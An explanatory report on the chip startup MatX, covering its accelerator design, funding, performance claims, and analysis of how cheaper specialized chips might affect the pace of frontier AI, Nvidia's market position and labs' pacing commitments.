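# MatX and debates over compute supply, cost and the pace of AI scaling

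## What MatX is building and what its founders promise

MatX is a chip company in Mountain View, California. Two former Google engineers, Reiner Pope and Mike Gunter, started it in late 2022 to design an accelerator (a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks) specialized for running very large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. It has a little over a hundred employees and about $600 million from investors, but it does not yet have a chip.

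MatX gets attention out of proportion to its size because AI companies improve their models largely by using more compute, the computing power needed to build and run them. The frontier labs, the few companies with the most capable models, now pay tens of billions of dollars for compute, and much of that money goes to Nvidia. A chip that gave the labs several times more computation per dollar could bring better models sooner. It could also weaken Nvidia and complicate the plans of governments that want to regulate AI by tracking chips. Most people who debate these effects are discussing specialized chips in general, while MatX's own claims are narrower and nearly all come from Pope.

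### Leaving Google

Pope spent about a decade at Google. In Frontier Systems' *Reiner Pope of MatX*, an interview for a Stanford class in 2026, he recounts starting in web development, moving to machine learning and chip design, and ending up at Google Brain, a research group, where he helped train PaLM, a forerunner of Gemini. He also wrote PaLM's software for inference, which means running a finished model for users, as opposed to training, which means building the model from data. Gunter worked on the architecture of the TPU, Google's in-house accelerator. (Pope is careful about his own part in that. When a student credited him with leading the second and third TPU generations, he answered that he had only helped with ideas for some later ones.)

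Pope and Gunter left because of the cost of serving large models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been public for more than a year, and insiders could see that it was remarkable but that nobody knew how to afford it. Pope says a web company could answer an ordinary query for something like a millionth of a cent and give the service away, while a GPT-3 query cost whole cents. In *Reiner Pope (MatX)*, an April 2026 episode of Sekar and Lyons's chip podcast, he said the new models were a hundred times more expensive than what companies were used to running, because they had a hundred billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) instead of fewer than one billion. Many people doubted that anyone could make a product out of such models. ChatGPT showed that it was possible when it came out in November 2022, one week after Pope and Gunter had left without knowing it was coming.

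Both founders had tried to get Google to build TPUs that handled much larger matrices and much less precise numbers, but the TPU team had other workloads to serve, including a large advertising one. StationLM's *Reiner Pope of MatX on accelerating AI with transformer-optimized chips* (2026) transcribes a February 2026 conversation on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, in which Pope argued that a startup is better placed to bet heavily on a single workload. If one startup fails, he said, another will succeed, whereas the next chip from Google or Nvidia has to work. By his account, investors were not persuaded until about two quarters after ChatGPT's release, when demand for GPUs (the graphics processors that Nvidia sells for AI) showed up in Nvidia's results.

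### The MatX One

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and the MatX One is designed mainly to do it. The chip uses a circuit called a systolic array, which Google's and Nvidia's chips also contain. In *Reiner Pope*, a May 2026 blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Pope showed how one multiplies a two-by-two matrix, with columns (0, 3) and (1, 2), by the vector (3, 7). Each column gives one number of the answer: 0×3 + 3×7 = 21, and 1×3 + 2×7 = 17. This takes four steps, each a multiplication and an addition.

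An ordinary processor core reuses one circuit for every such step, and each time it must first fetch three numbers from a small store nearby. The fetching takes more circuitry than the multiplication. With a store of just eight four-bit numbers, Pope's formulas give 96 AND gates (simple logic circuits) for selecting the inputs and 16 for multiplying them.

A systolic array is a grid of circuits, each storing one entry of the matrix. The 3 travels along the top row and the 7 along the bottom row. Each circuit multiplies the passing number by its entry, adds any sum from the circuit above, and sends the result down. The final sums, 21 and 17, come out of the bottom. The next vector then enters while the matrix stays in place. A 100-by-100 grid does 10,000 multiplications for every 100 numbers that enter, so a larger array uses a smaller share of its silicon to move data. Older TPUs had 128-by-128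 arrays.

A small matrix leaves most of a large array idle. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of many sub-networks, so the multiplications are smaller and more uneven. The MatX One therefore has a "splittable" systolic array, which can work as one large grid or several small ones. In its announcement of February 24, 2026, MatX claimed that this keeps the efficiency of a large array while getting "high utilization on smaller matrices". MatX has not published how the splitting works. SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup MatX raises $500M to speed up large language models* (2026) could only infer it from the name, although Pope says that prospective customers see the details under a confidentiality agreement.

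MatX also wants the chip to calculate with very short numbers. A circuit that multiplies a p-bit whole number by a q-bit one needs p × q AND gates and as many adders, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the circuit to a quarter of its size. The gain is somewhat smaller for the floating-point formats that AI chips use. On Nvidia's B300, for example, four-bit arithmetic runs three times as fast as eight-bit, rather than four. Pope calls numerics, the choice and handling of number formats, the best single source of improvement in chips over the past decade. Outsiders can judge this part of the design least, because MatX will probably not publish its methods until a year or two after the chip is out.

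Memory largely determines how fast a model answers, because the hardware must read the model's weights, or parameters, to write each token. Most accelerators keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that hold a lot but are comparatively slow. Reading all of the HBM takes around 20 milliseconds, Pope said on *Cheeky Pint*. Reading all of the SRAM, which is on the processor die itself, takes about one millisecond, but SRAM takes up silicon that could be used for arithmetic. Cerebras and Groq, two makers of specialized chips, have kept everything in SRAM. Their systems answer fast but handle too little work at once, and Pope considers their cost per token uncompetitive.

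The MatX One has both SRAM and HBM. It keeps the model's weights in SRAM and the KV cache in HBM. The KV cache holds intermediate results about the text so far, so that the model need not compute them again for each new token. Pope divides the memory this way because many chips can share the weights between them, while the cache grows with every user and every page of context, and spreading it over more chips does not help in the same way. He adds that a faster chip can also handle longer contexts. The number of requests in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one takes (Little's law), so a faster chip has fewer requests open at once and can give each one a larger share of the HBM.

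In exchange, MatX says it is willing to give up "small-model performance, low-volume workloads, and even ease of programming". According to its product page, it is aiming for models that use at least 7 billion parameters per token, and ideally 20 billion, with thousands of simultaneous users. For training, it wants runs of at least 10²² FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Difficult programming will not deter the customers Pope has in mind. He estimates that a frontier lab already has about 50 to 100 engineers for each kind of chip it uses, and their salaries are small next to the bill for the chips.

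### The promises

The product page also contains MatX's boldest claims. For the largest models, MatX offers "10× more computing power", which it says would let labs make models "an order of magnitude smarter and more useful". It predicts that "the world's best models will be available 3-5 years sooner". It also says that even a startup with only seed money, its first small round of investment, could afford to train its own "GPT-4-class model" from scratch and serve it to as much traffic as ChatGPT gets. The page is undated. It was online in March 2026, but the text may well be older, since its example of a strong model is GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

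None of these claims specifies which chip, from which year, is the baseline for the tenfold improvement. TechCrunch's *Nvidia challenger AI chip startup MatX raised $500M* gives the company's goal at the time of the February 2026 funding round as ten times better than Nvidia's GPUs for both training and inference, so MatX seems to have kept the figure. But Nvidia's products have improved in the meantime. Pope told the Stanford class that memory, interconnect and power density had all ended up a lot better than MatX expected when it started, and that the company had to shift its target to keep up.

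The promise about startups does not fit well with the rest of the plan. A company with seed funding does not have 50 engineers to spare for a new chip. An individual researcher, who according to MatX could train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch every day, would buy very little hardware. A cloud company could solve this by running MatX machines and renting them out by the hour, as Sacra's investment-research profile *MatX* suggests. Without a similar arrangement, the cheap training seems unlikely to reach anyone but the labs.

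In its February 2026 announcement, MatX claims "higher throughput on LLMs than any announced system", with latency as short as that of the SRAM-based chips. Throughput is the number of tokens a chip produces per second for all its users together, and latency is the wait for each token. The announcement doesn't include the tenfold figure or the years. Its latency claim is bolder than the one on the product page, where MatX ranks latency below performance per dollar and sets a target of less than 10 milliseconds a token for a 70-billion-parameter model. That target is only a little better than what Pope now expects of ordinary HBM chips.

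Pope's interviews are more modest about the future and more useful, because he explains how a chip could make a model smarter. He told the class that anyone can make a model cheaper by making it smaller, and that there is a "very straightforward recipe" for making it more intelligent, which is to make it bigger and more expensive. So he compares models by quality at equal cost. A lab with $10 billion to spend wants the best model it can get for that money, and if each operation costs less, that model can be larger. The argument is sensible but weaker than the one on the website, because it shows that less expensive operations allow better models, not how many years sooner they would arrive. Whether the website's "3-5 years" follows depends on how fast the labs would have got there anyway.

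Pope lists about five quantities that determine how well a chip runs a language model. He says MatX aims to match Nvidia on all of them and clearly beat it on arithmetic, SRAM and the links between chips. On HBM bandwidth, it aims only to match Nvidia. "We have the same amount of memory bandwidth and a lot more compute," he said. A lab that ran its current model on the chip unchanged would probably get only part of the gain. To get the rest, it would have to redesign the model to suit the chip, for instance by activating more experts per token or using MatX's lower-precision formats. Pope also expects the first sales to be for inference, because an inference cluster is a less risky purchase than a training cluster. If so, the chips would make answers cheaper before they made bigger training runs possible.

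### Money and development status

Jane Street, a trading firm, led the $500 million round of February 2026 together with Situational Awareness, the fund of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The chip companies Marvell and Alchip joined, as did Stripe's founders Patrick and John Collison, and Dwarkesh Patel. John Collison hosts *Cheeky Pint*, so two of Pope's more detailed public explanations of his chip took place in front of people who own part of his company. (Patel discloses this.)

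MatX put its value at several billion dollars but declined to be more exact, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026). Sacra puts it at about $4.65 billion, up from about $300 million in late 2024. In August 2026, Reuters reported that MatX was seeking new capital at a valuation of about $4 billion, after talks about a sale to Anthropic had lapsed (Cherney and Hu, *Anthropic in talks with chip start up MatX*). The investment firm Coatue has also discussed a joint venture involving MatX, according to The Information's *Coatue, MatX in Talks on New Multibillion Chip-Financing Venture*.

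MatX needs that kind of money because designing the chip costs less than manufacturing it at scale. Pope puts the cost of producing a chip in small volumes at roughly $100 million. He would like to ship several gigawatts' worth a year, and Nvidia's chips sell for $15 to $20 billion a gigawatt. When Sekar and Lyons asked what skeptics doubt most, he named manufacturing at that scale and said big parts of the challenge were still ahead.

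MatX credits Aschenbrenner with "the definitive memo on AGI" (AI that matches people in every area). Neither founder is known to have commented on the risks of such systems. The February announcement does not cover them, and neither Pope nor his hosts bring them up in the interviews with Frontier Systems and with Sekar and Lyons.

In February 2026 MatX expected tapeout, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, "in under a year". Taiwan's TSMC is the manufacturer, and *MatX Raises $500 Million to Challenge Nvidia in LLM Chips*, a Particle.news digest, gives 2027 as the target for first shipments. According to Sacra's profile, which covers events up to late August 2026, MatX had still not reached tapeout, and the company seems to have announced nothing since. MatX also needs packaging, racks, compilers and a supply of HBM, and Sacra warns that a delay in any of them could push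 meaningful revenue past 2027.

No MatX One chip exists yet, so every performance figure for it is a prediction, including the tenfold gain, the comparison with "any announced system", and the more than 2,000 tokens per second on large mixture-of-experts models that Sacra attributes to the company. Particle.news mentions "internal tests" in which the chip beat Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin Ultra, but those tests must have used a simulated chip.

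Pope says he chose to innovate in chip architecture partly because so much of it can be simulated, and that language models are simple enough to analyze well with a spreadsheet or some Python code. MatX trains small models from scratch and extrapolates to find out whether a model that suits the hardware is any good. Some of the chip's design features have already run in other companies' products. Google has used systolic arrays for a decade, and Pope cites Cerebras as proof that keeping weights in SRAM works. Nobody, inside or outside MatX, has yet measured the splittable array, the two memories and the new number formats working together on one chip.

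## Whether cheaper specialized chips would speed up frontier AI

On its product page, MatX goes straight from a tenfold gain in computing power to the best models arriving "3-5 years sooner". The argument needs five premises to get there:

1. The chip delivers its gain on the models that labs actually run.
2. Buyers get the saving, and the seller does not keep it all.
3. MatX, or a company like it, can make the chips in large numbers.
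4. Labs spend what they save on more compute.
5. More compute brings better models sooner.

Cheaper chips could still speed up frontier AI if some of the premises held only partly, but the losses would compound. Even if every premise held fully, the time saved would be less than MatX's figure.

### The ideal case

Suppose every premise holds and the whole industry gets ten times more compute overnight. If compute was already growing g-fold a year, a one-time k-fold gain (here k = 10) saves ln k / ln g years, which is how long compute would otherwise have taken to grow k-fold.

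Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in its *Data Insights* series in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals ln 10 / ln 2.5, or about 2.5 years of growth. The formula gives "3-5 years" only if growth is between 1.6-fold and 2.2-fold a year.

The gain is worth less at other growth rates. Epoch AI has also estimated growth in the total capacity of all AI chips, old and new, and has a figure for the compute used to train frontier language models.

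| What is growing | Growth per year | Value of a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| Total capacity of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 1.9 years |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 1.4 years |

Training compute is the closest measure to what MatX describes. But training runs can't grow fivefold a year forever if chip supply grows only 2.5-fold, because each run would need a larger share of the world's chips than the last. In the longer run, then, a tenfold gain seems equivalent to about 2.5 years of growth. Growth in chip supply could also slow further. It was about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of continued deceleration, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. If growth fell to twofold, a tenfold gain would equal 3.3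 years of growth and MatX's claim would hold, but only because supply from everyone else had grown more slowly than expected.

(MatX may have been comparing its chip with the rate at which chips alone improve, leaving out the growth in spending. That would give a larger number of years. But the labs' spending does grow, and it would bring better models without MatX.)

### The gain on real workloads

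The chip's raw speed is the easiest part to believe. In StationLM's transcript, Pope says it follows from the size of the multiplier grid and the clock speed. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 circuits does a million multiplications per tick, and a one-gigahertz clock ticks a billion times a second. He likes to estimate performance to within 30 or 40% before typing anything. But if someone advertises a chip by its FLOPs alone, he thinks people should ask whether anybody can use them.

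In the interview with Frontier Systems, he said a designer can improve arithmetic far more than memory or interconnect (the links between chips), because engineers have already pushed those two close to their physical limits. So MatX's tenfold gain must be mostly in arithmetic, and a lab would get all of it only on work limited by arithmetic.

Training is that sort of work. So is prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt, because the model can process many tokens in parallel and fetch each weight once for all of them. Decoding, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time, depends more on memory. MatX's chip holds the weights in SRAM but keeps the KV cache in HBM, where the company aims only to match Nvidia. Long contexts should therefore gain least, and Pope calls them one of the biggest bottlenecks on a model's speed. They are common in AI agents' work, since an agent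 may spend hours on one task and build up a long history.

Pope's work at Google gives MatX's case some support. He studied how models ran on different chips and found that many chips have more memory and interconnect than they need, because customers hate to run short of either. A designer can add arithmetic capacity until it uses up that surplus. This could bring a real gain, though hardly a tenfold one unless labs also redesign their models.

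Measuring chips only by FLOP per second can also understate progress. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP per second. Li used the index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while its capacity for eight-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. FLOP per second could easily overstate the progress made by a chip that adds arithmetic without increasing HBM bandwidth.

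### Who keeps the saving

According to Pope, chips are the largest cost of an AI data center, followed by electricity. Cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of electricity, the building or cooling. For example, if chips were 60% of the cost of computation and only their price fell, by a factor of ten, the total would fall from 100 to 40 + 6 = 46, making computation about 2.2 times cheaper. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that equals about ten months of growth.

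The 60% figure is probably high. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a 1.1-gigawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. At the $15 to $20 billion a gigawatt that Nvidia's chips sell for, the chips for such a site would make up 47 to 63% of that cost, and a smaller share once electricity was included. The comparison is rough because the site uses Amazon's chips. A chip that did ten times the work in the same rack, on the same power, would be much better than one that was only cheaper, because it would also spread all the other costs over more computation.

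Buyers may not get even the smaller saving. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which would give MatX little reason to settle for a modest margin. It could price its chips slightly below Nvidia's per token, sell all of them and keep most of the saving as profit. Nvidia already has the pricing power to do much the same. MatX's first customers have some leverage because the company needs their contracts to convince its suppliers, but later buyers would have to wait for competition to lower prices.

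### Making enough of them

In a shortage, however, the price of MatX's chips matters less than how much silicon and memory the company can get. If MatX got ten times as much computation out of the same silicon and memory, the world would have more compute no matter who kept the profit.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). In 2025, memory and packaging were scarcer than the processors themselves. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, but only about 12% of the advanced logic. This scarcity is a problem for a newcomer that needs HBM, but it also counts in favor of MatX's design, which uses relatively plentiful logic silicon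 for SRAM and arithmetic to get more work out of each stack of HBM.

That advantage may not last. On *Cheeky Pint*, Pope said he expected crunches "on all of the supply chain, really", including logic dies from TSMC (or perhaps Samsung) and HBM from its three makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. He also expected shortages of racks, which sound easy but have to take in enormous power, get rid of the heat and hold many stiff cables without degrading the signal, and of data centers, by which he mainly meant power and the grid. 卜's *Anthropic加码自研AI芯片*, a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting from August 2026, says Nvidia told investors that its processors would stay in tight supply through 2027, the year MatX hopes to ship its first chips.

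MatX leaves power and buildings to its customers and designs its racks to fit data centers built to Nvidia's standards. This spares the company a large risk but does not increase the supply of electricity. If a lab is short of power rather than money, a cheaper chip will help only if it also does more computation per watt.

Suppliers also have to be willing to take a risk on a startup. Pope says they like to have a variety of customers, but before reserving capacity for MatX they want to know whether it will exist in a year and whether anyone will buy its product. MatX reassures them by showing contracts from buyers, and it can pay for any special equipment a supplier needs. The chip itself could still cause a delay. Pope estimates that about half of first tapeouts need some rework. Repairing the metal layers costs around $100,000, while repeating the full tapeout costs about $30 million.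 Chips take four or five months to come back from the factory.

Coatue is reportedly considering a joint venture with MatX, to which it would contribute billions of dollars to buy memory and logic chips and to finance capacity at manufacturers such as TSMC, on the same footing as big established customers like Broadcom and Marvell. The Information broke the story, and Z Potentials' *速递｜Coatue考虑与AI芯片创企MatX成立合资企业，并提供数十亿美元资金* (2026) retells it in more detail. In September 2026 the talks were at an early stage and the terms could still change. Udinmwen's *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (2026) reports that Etched, a rival startup whose chip does only inference, has gained SK Hynix, one of the three HBM makers, as a shareholder. Either arrangement might help a startup get supplies sooner, but neither increases total supply in the near term, so most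 of what MatX gets in 2027 will be silicon and memory that another chip company would have used.

The gain from that substitution depends on how much silicon is shifted. As an illustration, if a share f of AI silicon went to chips ten times as productive as the rest, new capacity would rise from 1 to (1 − f) + 10f, or 1 + 9f. With f at 1%, capacity would be 9% higher, equivalent to about five weeks of growth at 2.5-fold a year. With f at 10%, it would be 90% higher, equivalent to about eight months.

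Supplying even 1% of the world's AI silicon would be a good start for MatX. When John Collison asked when he would be chatting with a model on a MatX chip, they settled on 2027, for users in something like a "1% experiment". Serving 1% of one product's users would take far less than 1% of the world's AI silicon. A 10% share is closer to Pope's ambition of several gigawatts a year, given that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

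Other specialized chips have already reached such volumes. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as two million of Nvidia's H100s. That was double the quarter before. The 2.5-fold growth already includes those TPUs, so adding any speedup from specialized chips to that trend would count part of it twice.

### What labs do with cheaper compute

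The fourth premise, that labs would spend any savings on more computing, is the safest. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Labs have responded by spending more. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic has also reportedly agreed to buy $36 billion of Google's chips and to rent $45 billion of computing from the cloud company Nscale.

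A lab that saved money by using MatX's chips might not spend it on a bigger training run, especially if it bought the chips for inference. Some of the benefit would still reach training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so a lot of the cost is inference. Researchers also use inference to run coding agents, and Epoch AI estimates that the value of the agents run by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month.

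Money could also run short. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If budgets stop growing, cheaper chips might only keep compute growing at its current rate. That would still be faster than without them, but the growth trend would not show a speedup.

### Compute, algorithms and data

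More compute does make better models. Pope's recipe of making the model bigger has worked for years, and MatX relies on it when extrapolating from its own small models. But the "3-5 years" figure holds only if compute almost alone sets the pace of AI progress.

Recent evidence counts against the view that cheaper chips would speed up frontier AI. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Hardware did not get cheaper that fast, so most of the fall must have come from better methods. Progress has also kept up while growth in the chip supply has slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on an index of many benchmarks, above what the earlier trend predicted, even though new chip capacity is growing less than half as fast as in 2023. The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because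 the leading labs' compute has grown faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

Bogaart and colleagues write that about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. By the formula above, that sevenfold gap would put China more than two years behind. Yet on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is only six or seven months behind the best closed ones. This comparison has obvious flaws. It sets countries beside individual labs, it covers only one field, and a follower can copy methods that a leader had to discover. Still, a lag of half a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute decides nearly everything.

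Better methods also reduce the time that a compute gain saves. Suppose, for illustration, that they triple what a lab can get from each FLOP every year. If chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold, and a tenfold gain would save 1.1 years instead of 2.5.

The best reply is that methods depend on compute too, because researchers find them by running experiments and, increasingly, by running agents that write the experiments. Ten times more compute might then speed up the discovery of methods as well, and the gain would be larger than the formula predicts. The strength of this effect seems to be the most important open question in the argument.

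Data is a separate limit. Pope says the labs have trained their models heavily on programming in Rust and Python, less on Verilog, the language of chip design, and hardly at all on chip architecture. To train a model on architecture, somebody would first have to find a way to score how good an architecture is, and a faster chip does not provide one.

### Whether sooner would be better

MatX presents faster AI progress as a benefit of its chips. In addition to its promise to startups, it describes individual researchers training 70-billion-parameter models several times a month on its product page. Collison argued on his podcast that if nothing else is in short supply, a chip with 20% more throughput means 20% more AI in the world. Pope agreed and added that the models would also be smarter. On this view, intelligence is useful nearly everywhere, so every year of delay means lost benefits,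 and lower prices keep the benefits from going only to those who can pay.

This case combines two arguments, and the one for wide access is stronger. Cheap inference would let more people use models that labs have already built and tested, without advancing the frontier. But a lab can also train models on the same chip, and Pope expects it to be excellent for training.

The main worry about advancing the frontier faster is that it leaves less time to prepare. If a dangerous capability arrives six months earlier, safety researchers lose six months in which to test models, find out why they misbehave and build safeguards. Cheaper compute would also speed up some of their work, but not legislation, public debate or agreements between rival companies.

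Cheaper compute also makes a pause easier to undo. If a lab stops training for a year while chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, it can resume with a run 2.5 times as large and soon make up much of the lost time. A better chip released during the pause would make that jump bigger. It would also lower the cost of continuing to train for anyone who never agreed to stop.

The question became practical on November 30, 2026, when both leading labs endorsed pacing development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants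 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

Cheaper chips would affect the two plans differently. If MatX supplied 1% of the world's AI silicon and delivered its promised tenfold improvement, it would roughly cancel out a six-week delay. The delay may matter less than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, from December 2026, the AI Futures Project modeled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A limit on ability would not change as compute got cheaper, so it should remain more effective. But labs would reach each limit sooner, with less time to prepare safeguards for the next step, and a company outside the agreement could afford to pass it earlier.

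## Nvidia's dominance and who would control the computing power

A few companies dominate each stage of AI computing supply. Nvidia leads in chip design, TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. A handful of labs and cloud companies own or rent much of the finished hardware. MatX competes only with the designers, since it would buy from the same factories as Nvidia and sell to the same labs. It could take a lot of business from Nvidia without much increasing the number of companies that control computing power.

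### Chip designers

In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Data centers supplied about 93% of the revenue. Nvidia keeps about 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. If price competition eliminated that profit, buyers would get roughly 2.3 times as many chips for their money (1 / 0.44), so most of a tenfold gain in computing per dollar would have to come from a better chip.

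Nvidia's share of the market is harder to measure. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centers, so sales figures leave out much of what they make. Nvidia's high prices also make its share of revenue larger than its share of computation. Google shipped about 800,000 TPUs in a single quarter, which makes it a serious competitor.

Nvidia's position also varies by customer. In May 2026 the business newsletter Stratechery noted that Nvidia was starting to report its sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, separately from its sales to other customers. Nvidia is trying to keep hyperscalers from treating its chips as interchangeable with others, while it supplies the whole system to everyone else. MatX is aiming at the largest buyers, the part of the market where Nvidia is already under the most pressure.

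### Software lock-in

The usual explanation for Nvidia's dominance is CUDA, its system for programming GPUs. Engineers use it to write kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, as fast as the hardware allows. CUDA kernels don't run directly on most other companies' chips, so a buyer who switches suppliers has to rewrite or convert them. Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia had built a large community of developers around CUDA, and that some earlier chip startups struggled to attract those developers because they had spent comparatively little on software.

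Pope calls the lock-in "pretty weak" for frontier labs. He told Collison that CUDA matters a great deal in gaming, where thousands of games depend on it, but that there are only about five frontier labs, each with one main language model. Kernel programmers cost a lab far less than its chips do, and their work, done well, can easily double the software's performance. Labs already rewrite much of their software for each new generation of chips.

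Some rough numbers support him. Suppose that moving to a new chip takes 100 engineers who cost $2 million each a year, or $200 million a year. If the chip cuts computing costs by 20%, the move pays for itself once the lab is spending $1 billion a year on the work it transfers. Anthropic spent almost ten times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company that spends $10 million a year on computing would save $2 million, enough for only one such engineer. MatX would supply a compiler and debugging tools, but Pope told Sekar and Lyons that labs will always write the final kernels themselves because they want to keep their model architectures secret.

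He also says that every frontier lab except Google, which has long relied on its own TPUs, now uses more than one kind of chip, partly to gain negotiating power. So CUDA probably won't stop a frontier lab from buying MatX's chips, though it could easily stop nearly everyone else.

CUDA may not be the main form of lock-in, however. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that Nvidia's advantage was never really about CUDA. He thinks the largest gains come from designing the model, the kernels and the chip together. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for example, shaped the experts in its model to fit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and TPUs struggle to run the model. Hiring more programmers doesn't solve that, because the model itself may also have to change.

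MatX could eventually have some lock-in of its own. Labs will get the most from its chip if they redesign their models for it, and a lab that had done so would find it expensive to go back to Nvidia.

### Rival chips and Nvidia's response

Several competitors are further along than MatX. OpenAI unveiled its Jalapeño inference chip in June 2026 and planned to deploy it in its own infrastructure by the end of the year, according to Sacra's *MatX dependent on five or six buyers*. Meta says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips. OpenAI and Meta are the sort of customers MatX needs, and if MatX has only five or six plausible buyers, losing one to an in-house chip would remove a large part of its market.

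Pope answers that five labs buying from one supplier could pay for five times as much research and development as each could alone. A lab that designs its own chip hopes to fit it exactly to its model, but the chip takes several years to reach production and the model will have changed by then. This is a good argument for a shared supplier, though it applies to Nvidia as much as to MatX.

Among the startups, Etched already has a paying customer. It shipped its first rack in July 2026 to Jane Street, the trading firm that also co-led MatX's February round. In August Jane Street led a $700 million investment that valued Etched at $21 billion, as ChinaTechNews' *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026) reports. Etched says it has more than $1 billion in contracts, some of them with frontier AI companies. Fractile, a British startup, was at a much earlier stage when Fortune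 wrote about it in 2024. It aimed for 20 times the performance per watt of any existing AI hardware, and it was building its software alongside the chip to avoid the mistake earlier startups had made.

Nvidia has responded partly by agreeing in December 2025 to license technology from its rival Groq for $20 billion, Z Potentials notes. Pope says Nvidia now offers racks of Groq chips beside its own. The combination resembles MatX's plan to join fast SRAM with large HBM, but Pope argues that Nvidia's version loses some efficiency because the two kinds of memory are in separate packages. Still, customers can get part of the benefit from a supplier they already use.

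Nvidia also reportedly plans to buy a stake in d-Matrix, another inference-chip startup, at a valuation near $5 billion. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia Is Funding the Chip Startup Built to Beat It* (2026) relays that report and describes an earlier agreement to put d-Matrix's next chip, due in late 2027, into Nvidia's racks using Nvidia's interconnect. Nvidia could still earn money from the rest of the rack if a customer chose d-Matrix's chip over a GPU, so having more chip designers would not necessarily make Nvidia much weaker.

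### Anthropic's talks with MatX

Cherney and Hu (2026) reported for Reuters in August, in *Anthropic planned, then abandoned $7 billion purchase of MatX, sources say*, that Anthropic had discussed buying MatX for roughly $7 billion to speed up its own chip development. Two people briefed on the matter described the talks, and a third said they had turned into a discussion about a partnership. Reuters could not find out why the purchase had stalled. Anthropic declined to comment and MatX did not respond, so the account relies only on unnamed sources, as The Next Web's *Anthropic planned a $7bn takeover of chip startup MatX, then walked away* points out. Neither company seems to have announced a partnership since.

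Anthropic had other options. It was meeting several chip startups at the time, and it hired Amir Salek, a veteran of Google's chip program, that same week. In early July, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) had described another early-stage project, for which Anthropic had not yet committed to a design. According to 卜, Anthropic says it will keep buying from several suppliers, including Nvidia and Google, while it builds up its own chip team. Cherney and Hu thought Anthropic's interest in MatX might mean it wanted a chip for training, since OpenAI and most of the startups were concentrating on inference.

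Reports conflict on what MatX is worth. In late August, one of Reuters' sources said the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $4 billion, roughly its February valuation. Less than two weeks later, The Information reported that Coatue was discussing a round at no less than twice the February figure, or about $8 billion. Both reports could be true, because the terms were unsettled and Coatue's interest may have raised the price. Anthropic had considered paying far more than $4 billion for MatX, but less than $8 billion.

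A purchase would have put a supplier to the whole industry under one lab's control, and other labs would have had to buy from a competitor or do without. Any lab that had already started moving its software to MatX would have been in an awkward position, especially since customers share their workloads with MatX under confidentiality agreements during the sales process.

A partnership could have much the same effect if Anthropic reserved most of the early chips. MatX will probably not make many in its first year, so one large order could take nearly all of them even without an exclusivity clause. MatX has good reason to accept such an order because it needs contracts to show its suppliers.

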